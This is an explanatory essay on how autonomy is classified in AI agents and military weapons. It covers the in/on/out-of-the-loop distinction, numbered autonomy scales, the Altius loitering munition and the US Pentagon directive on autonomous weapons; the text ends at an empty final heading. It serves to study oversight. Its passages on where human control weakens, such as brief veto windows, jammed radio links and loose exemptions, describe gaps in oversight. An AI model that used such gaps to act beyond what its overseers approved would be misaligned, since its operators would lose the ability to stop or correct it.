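# Levels of autonomy in deployed AI systems and the move from assistance to action in defence

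## What separates an AI system that assists from one that acts?

Engineers use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which a system carries out a task without a person deciding or approving each step. A spelling checker that underlines a word has very little autonomy, because the writer still makes every change. A thermostat has a good deal within its one small job, because it turns the heating on and off without anyone's approval. AI has widened the range of jobs that people can hand over in this way. Software companies now sell agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools or taking actions. Armed forces buy drones that can search for a target as well as fly to one.

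How far have armed forces moved from software that advises people to systems that act? Does a person who only supervises such a system still control the result? When does independent action by these systems become a practical problem for governments, and how do laws, treaty talks and supply contracts address it?

### Four steps in any task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a classic of the field, splits the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying that action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, which gives a finer description than calling the whole machine autonomous or not.

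Suppose a hospital buys software that collects chest scans and marks likely tumours by itself, and a doctor then decides on a treatment and gives it. With cruise control, the driver watches the road, judges it and picks a speed, and the car only holds that speed. The two machines might well get the same score on a single scale of autonomy, which would hide how differently they fail. The hospital software can miss a tumour, but cruise control can work perfectly and still hold a speed that is dangerous for the road.

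The model came with a caution that automation changes people's work and does not simply reduce it. The doctor who used to search the scan now checks the software's search, which requires a different kind of attention.

Military aircraft can also be more autonomous in some tasks than in others. Anduril Industries, a Californian company that makes AI-based weapons, has built an uncrewed jet called the YFQ-44A, or Fury. According to a company statement reported by Janes, the jet follows its mission plan alone, adjusts its own throttle and flight controls, and returns to land at the push of a button, while an operator watches but does not fly it remotely. The jet is therefore highly autonomous in flight, but that does not determine who would choose its targets. A buyer could leave that decision entirely to people without changing how the aircraft flies.

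### What happens if the person does nothing

An AI system assists if its output has no effect until a person decides to use it, and acts if its output takes effect unless a person stops it. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether the work would go ahead while the person in charge was away.

This test does not depend on how clever the software is. The same model could write replies for an email program that leaves them in the drafts folder and for one that sends them after ten minutes unless the user cancels. Similarly, one version of a weapons officer's software might ask for permission to strike, while another counts down to a strike that the officer may cancel. The two screens might look much alike, but if the officer freezes or is busy with something else, only the second version strikes.

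What happens when a person does nothing can also change partway through a task. Many guided weapons do not attack until someone gives the order, but after that the onboard software steers the last stretch by itself, and the attack continues without further human input.

A fair objection to putting this much weight on the default is that approval can be so easy to give that it hardly matters. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares an agent that can earn money entirely on its own with one that can do so only after its user gives a simple approval. According to the essay, the two carry similar risks because approving takes so little effort. This seems right, and it limits what the default can establish. The default shows where a person has the chance to refuse, but not how carefully they check before approving. An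 assistive system can do great harm if its users accept whatever it proposes.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe the human role by its place in a loop, the cycle of decisions from noticing something to acting on it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the system's actions or can stop them once it is activated.

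At the moment of attack, a weapon with a human in the loop is assisting, and a weapon with a human on the loop or out of it is acting. A supervisor is on the loop only if they could step in, so an operator whose radio link has failed is out of the loop, even if they are still assigned to supervise the weapon.

ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a weapon with no human in the loop after launch. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and dives on a target once it finds one. When it reaches the area, it turns on its seeker and runs each image through a classifier, which is software trained to sort pictures into kinds. If an image matches a Russian tank, the weapon destroys the tank, and nobody can recall it in the meantime. Otherwise, the software moves to the next image. The person who launched the weapon had, in theory, the training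 to know its limits, but they decided only to attack a kind of target in a certain place, without seeing or choosing the particular tank.

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for much the same four steps, from finding a target to attacking it, followed by an assessment of the damage. When officials or companies speak of a human in the loop, they generally mean that a person makes the decision to attack. A force can therefore truthfully say it has a human in the loop while software does nearly all the work before and after that decision.

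### Capability, autonomy and permission

Discussions of these systems conflate three things that can vary separately. Capability is how well a system performs. Autonomy is what it does without approval. Authorised autonomy is what the system's owner permits it to do alone, which can differ from what it is technically able to do alone.

Civilian software shows why capability and autonomy should be treated as separate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes autonomy as a deliberate design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background, doing many sums without supervision. Better systems are not automatically more independent, though people tend to assume they are. Owners may well allow a system more independence as its performance improves,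 but that is a choice, and a developer can decline to make it.

For weapons, the distinction also depends on permission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate with full autonomy, but armed forces field them under tighter rules, so only doctrine and policy put them in a lower class of autonomy. On this view, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends partly on its capabilities and partly on whether someone has chosen to let it use them.

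An owner can keep a weapon from attacking on its own either by writing the software so that the weapon cannot attack until it receives a command, or by leaving the function in place and ordering crews not to use it. Either limit can be lifted faster than a new weapon can be built, since the first may need only a software update and the second only a new order. Both limits are also hard to detect from outside. An inspector who examined a drone could work out what it is able to do, but would still need to see the orders to know which functions crews are allowed to use.

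### One drone, three classes

Anduril's Altius drone launches from a tube, unfolds its wings, tail and propeller, and flies as a small aeroplane. Area-I developed it, and Anduril bought that company in 2021. The US Army had used the original Altius 600 heavily in tests of scouting drones that launch from helicopters. Two armed versions followed, the 600M and the larger 700M, which Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* covered when they were announced. The 700M carries a warhead of up to 33 pounds, about the same weight as a Hellfire missile's warhead.

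NPR's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024) reports that a user can program the Altius drone before takeoff to attack a target with no remote pilot. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told NPR that the drone can "look for targets, identify targets and fly into those targets", and presented this as an advantage in Ukraine, where Russian jamming cuts the signal between drones and their pilots. If a soldier programs and launches an Altius and cannot call it back, the human is out of the loop, and US policy would class the drone as an autonomous weapon system. NPR was describing what the drone can do, not a particular attack it had carried out this way.

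Anduril marketed the drone as one class lower. According to Just Security, the company advertised it with an "operator on the loop", meaning that the drone can run the entire mission while the operator supervises and can intervene if something goes wrong. The US calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

Reported practice is even more restrictive. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that once the Altius drone has identified a possible target, the operator must decide whether to engage or abort. This keeps a human in the loop and makes the drone a semi-autonomous weapon in US terms. Co-founder Trae Stephens took the same position in Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023). He argued that someone should be accountable for every decision that could kill, and asked who would be to blame if a machine made a mistake.

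The same airframe with the same software can fall into any of three classes, depending on a setting or an order.

In EDGE23, a 2023 US Army exercise, a person made the decision to attack, while software did most of the information gathering and much of the planning. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023) describes Anduril's Lattice software flying one Altius drone as a decoy for enemy air defences while another manufacturer's drone searched a wide area for missile radars. When that drone picked up signals, the software sent two more Altius drones, one with sensors and one with a warhead, to look more closely. TWZ's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) reports that after the drones identified a surface-to-air missile site, a soldier designated it as hostile and authorised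 the strike, and the software then sent the sensor drone to assess the damage without a further order.

Unmanned Systems Technology reports that the software tasked the pair of drones, while TWZ reports that a single operator tasked them through the software. The difference had no lethal consequences in an exercise, but a system's classification depends on such details, and outsiders mostly learn them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer has reasons to stress independence to some audiences and human control to others. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

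Even Anduril's own statements are not easy to reconcile. In its press release on the 700M, reprinted in ASDNews' *ALTIUS-700M Hits All Targets in Successful Test of Largest Loitering Munition* (2024), the company promised that the operator keeps "decisive control over tasking and terminal execution", the last part of the attack. In the same month, it told TWZ that onboard software manages that last part once a person has given the command. Both can be true if the operator can still call off the dive. If the operator can do nothing after giving the command, "decisive control" over the last part means only the ability to start it.

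More recent descriptions are no more exact. *Seasats pairs Quickfish USV with Anduril's long-range loitering munition* (Bahtic, November 2026) reports that the boat maker Seasats launched a 600M loitering munition from an uncrewed vessel, and that operators can direct both craft from a ground station anywhere in the world. "Direct" could mean approving each attack, or setting a mission and watching it run.

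Ukraine's security service stopped using the Altius drone in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The drones lost communication and missed their targets under Russian electronic warfare. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets, and it has defended a wider run of crashes and testing mishaps as trial and error, as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anduril CEO*. These failures do not move the Altius from one class to another, because a drone's autonomy does not depend on its accuracy. They do bear on whether the drone needs permission to attack, because an operator's approval has to travel over a radio link, and an owner who keeps losing that link has a reason to let the drone finish the attack alone.

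## How do general scales of autonomy work, and why do they disagree?

Buyers and regulators understandably want a standard way to describe systems like the Altius drone, which moves between three weapon classes when someone changes a setting or an order. *INSYTE*, a 2025 paper by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues on classifying AI systems, traces the usual method, a scale of numbered levels, to factory automation in the 1950s. Engineers have since written scales for cars, ships, mines, railways, surgical robots and spacecraft.

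Nearly all general scales of autonomy start with a person doing everything and end with a machine that works without people. They differ in what changes between those two ends. On some scales it is how much of the work the machine does, and on others it is what remains for the user to do. Other scales are based on the conditions the machine can handle, or on how much damage a mistake would do.

### Ten ways to divide a decision

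Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a widely cited ladder of ten levels while reviewing how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. In the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reprinted in 2000, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything, and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
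3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always tells the person.
8. The computer acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

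This scale measures how a person and a computer divide a decision. A system counts as assistive up to level 5 and as acting from level 6 upwards.

The steps differ greatly in size. Going from level 5 to 6 changes what happens when the operator does not respond, whereas going from 8 to 9 only changes who decides whether the operator is told afterwards. A system at level 9 acts no more independently than one at level 7, but its owner will find it harder to learn of a mistake in time to prevent the next one.

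The wording of level 6 also changed. In the 1978 version, the computer tells the person in plenty of time to stop it, whereas in the 2000 version the person has only a restricted time to veto the action. A system that allows very little time for a veto fits the 2000 wording but arguably not the 1978 wording.

### A score for each step

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought the ten levels applied mainly to one of their four steps, choosing an action. They rated the other three from low to high. For acquiring information, for example, software rates lower if it highlights some items but still shows the rest than if it hides the rest. For carrying out an action, the rating depends on how much manual work the machine replaces.

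They also suggested how designers might choose a level for each step. The designer first considers how a proposed level would affect the person's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether the person might trust the machine too much or lose skills. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Consequences therefore help designers choose a level, but they are not part of the score.

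SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic control, later gave each of the four steps its own numbered levels, according to Porter and colleagues.

### Driving levels and their conditions

The most widely known ladder is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016:

- At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
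- At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed.
- At level 2 it controls both, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible.
- At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it asks.
- At level 4 the car can also bring itself to safety without anyone's help, still only under certain conditions.
- At level 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a competent human could.

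The standard's name for those conditions is the operational design domain. A manufacturer might limit a system to motorways, daylight, dry weather or the streets of one city. The level is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the domain, because it doesn't measure how widely the system can operate. A shuttle that drives itself with nobody on board along a single campus road is at level 4, while a car that steers itself across a continent under its driver's supervision is at level 2.

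Armed forces can similarly limit a weapon to a certain area, period and kind of target. But an enemy will try to fool the weapon by disguising vehicles and jamming radio signals, so the weapon's maker can promise much less than a carmaker can about whether conditions will match the ones it designed for.

### What remains for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang base the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on the user's role. They illustrate it with an agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user always asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release.

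- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when the user clicks a button.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
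- **Level 4, approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck, for example at a login page, or when it needs a signature for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs, and their only control is an emergency switch that shuts the agent down.

The essay used public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025 to place Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. One of its examples for level 5 was Voyager, a research agent that plays the video game Minecraft. An agent at the highest level is not necessarily the most capable or the most dangerous.

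A low level on the essay's scale does not guarantee that there is a human in the loop, because the essay defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI system. This definition makes sense for office software in which one agent hands work to another. But if it were applied to weapons, a missile that fired only on the command of battle-management software would have an "operator" and sit at level 1, even if no person took part.

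### Certificates for agents

The same essay proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body might be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a new version.

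Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and surroundings, so a developer who added a tool would have to renew it. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. A software update that unlocked a new way of attacking would invalidate a drone's certificate. If a drone could already attack alone but its crew had orders not to let it, the drone would presumably need a certificate for the higher level from the start.

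The essay suggests an "assisted evaluation" for finding an agent's level. The tester sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on its tasks without help. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure fits badly with the essay's own argument that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that never consults anyone and gets most things wrong would need a great deal of help to pass, so it would score near the bottom of the scale, even though it would act alone in real use. A weapons inspector would particularly want to catch that case. Feng and colleagues present the procedure only as a sketch, and a tester could improve it by also recording what the agent does when nobody answers.

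### A munition with a ten-second veto

Suppose a loitering munition circles an area until its software classifies an object as a tank. The munition alerts the operator, waits ten seconds and attacks unless the operator vetoes.

This is fairly clearly level 6 on the ten-level scale. It would still be level 6 if the operator had ten minutes to veto the action, or two seconds. The scale records that a veto exists, but not whether anyone could use it sensibly.

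No level of the user-role scale fits the munition exactly. A level 4 user must approve consequential actions, such as an attack on a tank, but this operator doesn't have to approve anything. A level 5 user can only watch or shut everything down, whereas this operator can also refuse one attack and leave the munition searching for another target. Level 5 is the closer fit because the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. A manufacturer could still argue for level 4 because the operator can refuse any target.

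Scoring the four steps separately brings out a difference that both ladders miss. Two munitions can have the same ten-second veto and give their operators very different chances of using it well:

| Step | Munition that sends live video | Munition that sends only an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The software searches, and the operator sees the same pictures | The software searches, and the operator sees none of the pictures |
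| Analysing it | The software identifies a tank, and the operator can check | The software identifies a tank, and the operator has to trust it |
| Choosing an action | Level 6: it attacks unless vetoed within ten seconds | Level 6: it attacks unless vetoed within ten seconds |
| Carrying it out | The software flies the dive | The software flies the dive |

All of these scores apply only while the radio link works. If jamming cuts the link, a munition programmed to attack anyway does so with no human in the loop, while one programmed to hold fire becomes harmless. Both versions are at level 6 when the link works, so a buyer would have to ask separately what happens when it fails.

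### Newer scales give newer answers

Researchers and companies kept producing scales in 2026. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, includes some that rank an agent by the tasks it can perform, some by its role and some by the user's role. One scale in the compendium reserves the term "AI as an agent" for its fully autonomous top level, although most of the products that companies now sell as agents are far below that level.

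*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of software developers at Microsoft, uses five levels adapted from older work by Endsley and Kiris. At level 2 the AI suggests. At level 3 it may do the work, but the result takes effect only after the developer signs off. At level 4 it decides and acts by default, but the developer can veto it. The munition fits level 4 exactly. The scale also puts a clear boundary between levels 3 and 4, where approval stops being compulsory. The same boundary separates an assistive system from an acting one.

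Consequences matter more in a scale by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system from C1 to C5 for capability, meaning what it can do, and from A1 to A5 for authorised autonomy, meaning what its owner allows it to do. A reviewer first rates capability, which limits how much freedom the system can have, and then lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every task and corrects any error directly, the company should not deploy the system in that form.

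At A3, an agent carries out several steps under supervision. Its actions must have approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the harm. The paper's example of a reversible action is a coding agent committing changes to a repository from which people can restore earlier versions. Commands to an industrial chemical process do not count as reversible. At A4, people set the goal and limits beforehand but do not approve individual actions, which may be irreversible.

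The munition resembles an A3 system because its operator watches each attack. But the attack needs no approval and nobody can reverse an explosion, so A3 fits only if a ten-second veto counts as a way of limiting harm. A cautious reviewer would put the munition at A4. A document-filing program with the same veto could stay at A3, because someone could move the documents back.

On Mirsky's six-level scale, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains it, a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task alone, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The agents in that study could send email, run commands and manage files, but still reached only level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when they needed to hand over control. A munition that dives on anything its software labels a tank probably belongs at level 2 as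 well. Removing the human veto would not raise its level, because it would still be unable to recognise the limits of its competence.

A salesman could therefore call the weapon "level 2" or "level 6" and be telling the truth both times.

### The case against levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by a task force of the US Defense Science Board, advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense, had reviewed many studies of levels that the Pentagon had paid for and concluded that they did not help designers much and in some ways did harm.

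The board first objected that a machine does not have a single level of autonomy. A drone may navigate by itself while one person controls its camera and another approves its route, and these roles may change during the flight. The board also thought that the military had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment, but programme managers had turned it into a development plan in which each new system should reach a higher level than the last.

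The board thought this led them to build clever functions and neglect how people and machines would work together. The resulting systems were brittle: they worked well in expected situations but needed extra staff when something unexpected happened. The board's example of a system stretched beyond its design was drone operations, which were planned for 20 orbits, or continuous patrols, but grew to 85. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. This is good evidence that uncrewed aircraft had not saved much labour, but weaker evidence against levels of autonomy, since demand had outrun the plan and might have done so under any scheme.

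The board wanted designers to examine a system from three angles instead: who is using it, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of work changes over the mission; and how to balance five trade-offs, such as the one between performing very well in expected conditions and adapting to surprises. For the munition, this would be an improvement over a single number, which leaves out the commander. The operator has ten seconds, but a commander may have spent hours choosing the area and the kind of target.

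The board was not neutral, however, because its instructions were to find ways for the military to use autonomy more aggressively. One of its objections to levels was that they fed fears of machines out of control. It assured commanders that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree. That is hard to reconcile with a loitering munition that nobody can recall after launch, unless "supervise" includes the decision to launch it.

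Porter and colleagues argue more broadly that a single ladder combines characteristics that can vary separately, and that many possible systems therefore have no proper level. Carmakers have resorted to "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because it is unclear where level 3 begins. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. A person must be ready to take over a level 3 car, but under one maritime scale, nobody has to be ready to take over a level 3 ship. When the UK Parliament debated its law on automated vehicles, a minister complained that "the SAE levels lack the precision needed for technical standards".

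Levels also make it easy to mislead people in both directions. A company can describe a risky system as "just" level 1 or 2, while a name like "Autopilot" makes people think a level 2 car is safer than it is.

Their alternative, INSYTE, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the scores as a shape on an eight-axis chart. Two dimensions describe the design: how much engineers left unspecified, and how well the system adapts to change. Two cover the range and complexity of its tasks, and two cover how varied and changeable its surroundings are. The last two are independence from human intervention and from constant monitoring.

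Rating intervention and monitoring separately makes the munition easier to classify. It rates high for independence from intervention because it can complete its attack without anyone stepping in, but low for independence from oversight because its owner intends someone to watch it all the time. It would also score near zero for range of tasks, because it does only one thing.

But six ratings on eight dimensions allow 6⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 million, and a regulator could hardly write rules for them without first deciding which dimensions matter most. A more serious problem for weapons is that none of the eight dimensions measures how much harm a failure would cause, so a munition and a harmless sorting machine could get much the same ratings. Porter and colleagues discuss a rival scheme for AI agents that does rate an agent's impact on the world, though they find it too coarse in other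 respects.

Levels of autonomy may also fail to predict how people behave. Responding to comments by Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They wrote that models built on the four steps of information processing may not describe what operators do in complex plants and control rooms, where observations often don't match the predictions. They wanted research to move away from artificial laboratory tasks. If they are right, a designer cannot tell from a system's level how attentive its operator will be.

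### Why people keep using them

Many people use levels to assess systems rather than design them, such as buyers comparing bids and regulators deciding which systems need a closer look. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' own agents by risk, adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues and cites the SAE levels as proof that such scales can anchor regulation. Some US states have written the SAE levels into law, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge, despite the minister's complaint.

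Zheng and colleagues stopped at five levels to keep their scheme simple enough to use. At a large company, lawyers and risk managers review AI systems alongside engineers, and they may apply a scheme inconsistently or ignore it if it is too complicated. Choudhuri and colleagues considered scoring the four steps separately, but chose one number per task so they could compare jobs as different as fixing bugs and mentoring colleagues.

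The Defense Science Board's advice and the regulators' habit therefore conflict less than they seem to. A level is a poor specification for an engineer, for the reasons the board gave, but it can still be a reasonable way to decide which systems get a stricter review. The Pentagon seems to have reached a similar position, since it sorted weapons into its own categories only four months after the board reported. The level is not enough for the review itself, however. For the munition, a reviewer would also need to know the area and kinds of target, how long the veto lasts, what the operator sees and what happens when the link fails.

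### Do raters agree?

A short label is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Zheng and colleagues make this a design principle because approvals and accountability depend on the label, but there is little evidence that raters agree.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) rates AI systems on seven dimensions. Only one person made each of its six assessments, and in one case a developer rated their own system. The paper describes the scores as provisional and the agreement between raters as unknown. It also notes that averaging the levels assumes equal gaps between them, which nobody has established. The same caution applies to any arithmetic on the ten levels of the 1978 scale.

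Choudhuri and colleagues assigned levels using fixed rules, which should make the results more consistent. But they were sorting developers' written survey answers, which is easier than judging a working system, whose behaviour may depend on settings the rater cannot see.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an AI model for mathematics and search, comes closest to testing a scale on real work. Nine of the model's main contributors each used a five-level scale to rate how far AI could take responsibility in 11 kinds of research and development work. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms were at level 2, with no rating above 3. The report concludes that levels suit individual tasks better than whole workflows, which supports the Defense Science Board's first complaint. Its error bars show the spread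 between raters, but all nine had worked on the same project with the same tools, whereas a weapons inspector and a manufacturer would start with much less in common.

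## How do armed forces classify autonomy in weapons?

The US armed forces classify autonomy in weapons by who selects the target, not by numbered levels. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds the whole Department of Defense. The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. A weapon's category matters to its developer because it largely determines whether the weapon needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

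Two people who worked on the directive have explained it publicly. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates the new text line by line. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and his *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) tries to correct what he considers myths about it. Both know what the drafters meant, but they are also judging their own work.

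### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of the directive, defines three kinds of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose design lets an operator step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
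- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

A supervised weapon is therefore still an autonomous weapon in US terms, because it attacks unless someone stops it.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself through the last stretch. The operator only has to decide what to attack. Software can do nearly all of three of the four steps in any task, and much of the fourth.

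A weapon is defined as autonomous by what it can do, but as semi-autonomous by what people intend it to do. Anduril's Altius drone seems to fit both definitions, since it can reportedly attack without a pilot while its operators reportedly approve each attack. The 2023 text partly addresses this overlap by requiring senior approval for any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. Scharre points out that many existing systems have several modes, including the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defences. But the rule covers modes in which someone intends the weapon to act autonomously, so a manufacturer could still argue that an ability nobody plans to use is not a mode.

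Homing missiles that find their target only after launch are also hard to classify. The crew fires towards a target it has chosen, and the missile later switches on its seeker and attacks what it finds. The directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if they rely on crews' tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on, but it sets no minimum probability. A missile fired at a lone warship on an empty sea clearly qualifies, but the same missile fired into a crowded strait might not.

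Until 2023 the directive did not define "specific target group", a term that Scharre writes caused considerable confusion. It now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and not a type of target, such as one model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. An operator who picks "the tanks on that road" has selected a group, whereas "any T-72 in that valley" only describes a type and leaves the weapon to select the targets. The loitering munition that ChinaTalk describes, which compares each image with a Russian tank, is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the area and the kind of target.

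### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

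Formal development starts only after engineers have matured the technology and completed a preliminary design. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, prototypes or experiments, so a company can build and fly a fully autonomous prototype before any of these officials look at it. However, fielding covers all operational use, including that of a prototype.

Before development, the officials mainly check designs and plans. They verify that:

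- the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or ask for more instructions;
- the way it selects targets takes account of the risk to everything else;
- the design limits failures and makes tampering difficult;
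- the developer has plans for realistic tests, including against an enemy trying to defeat the weapon;
- any AI in it will follow the department's ethical principles for AI;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check that tests have shown that trained operators can exercise judgment with the finished weapon and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail, and lawyers must have finished their full review.

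The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It does not give a figure for these levels, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

An approved weapon must also go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. It could matter a lot for weapons that run on AI, since a software update can change which objects a drone attacks. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgment, and the armed service that owns the weapon has an obvious interest in deciding that a change is too small to require new reviews. The 2023 text created a working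 group of officials that can advise on doubtful cases.

Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist that every weapon should be able to pass anyway. If so, their main effect is to require three senior people to sign off on the decision. That is still useful, because it prevents a programme manager who wants a weapon in service from making the decision alone.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) allowed the reviewing officials to request a waiver, but not for the legal review. The 2023 text dropped that exception. Scharre notes that it also replaced an "and" with an "or", so in theory any one of the officials can now make the request. Dropping the exception probably matters less than it seems to, because another part of the directive still requires the armed services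 to have lawyers review these weapons.

Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The department was still saying little three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security infers from the directive that the US does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for attack, and knows of no reports to the contrary. But the Pentagon has not said so directly, and the directive would permit such a weapon once the officials approved it.

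### Weapons that need no senior review

Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

| Exempt weapon | Conditions | What changed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which people intend it to work as an autonomous weapon | The condition about modes is new |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends people | It attacks only equipment, to stop urgent or overwhelming attacks on a base, vehicle or ship with people in it | It no longer has to be at the base or on the vehicle it defends |
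| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or ships | It attacks only equipment | The whole exemption is new |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks | It attacks only equipment | Little |

Exempt weapons still go through testing, legal review and the Pentagon's ordinary approvals. Officials must also record why a weapon is exempt, which Scharre describes as a box to tick so that nothing is overlooked.

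The exemption for defending people exists largely because of weapons that armed forces have used for decades. The Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980, shoots down missiles and aircraft that get close to a ship. A person normally controls it directly. Horowitz explains that if more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. The operator may not have time to approve each shot during a missile attack, and the gun can only hit things near the ship.

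The directive's word for equipment is "materiel", which excludes people as targets but includes aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside them. Under the exemption, a weapon still needs senior approval to target individual soldiers, but not to shoot down a piloted aircraft.

Scharre also noticed a gap in the exemption for defending uncrewed craft. A supervised weapon that protects people is exempt only when it provides local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks, but the directive does not repeat this limit for a weapon that protects a drone. This could become the directive's loosest part as uncrewed fleets grow. A drone boat patrolling near an enemy coast will often be under some threat, and its owner could describe many attacks as defence of the boat.

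The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which seem to include most software that recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by counting software that commands a munition as itself an autonomous weapon. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

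### Judgment without a human in the loop

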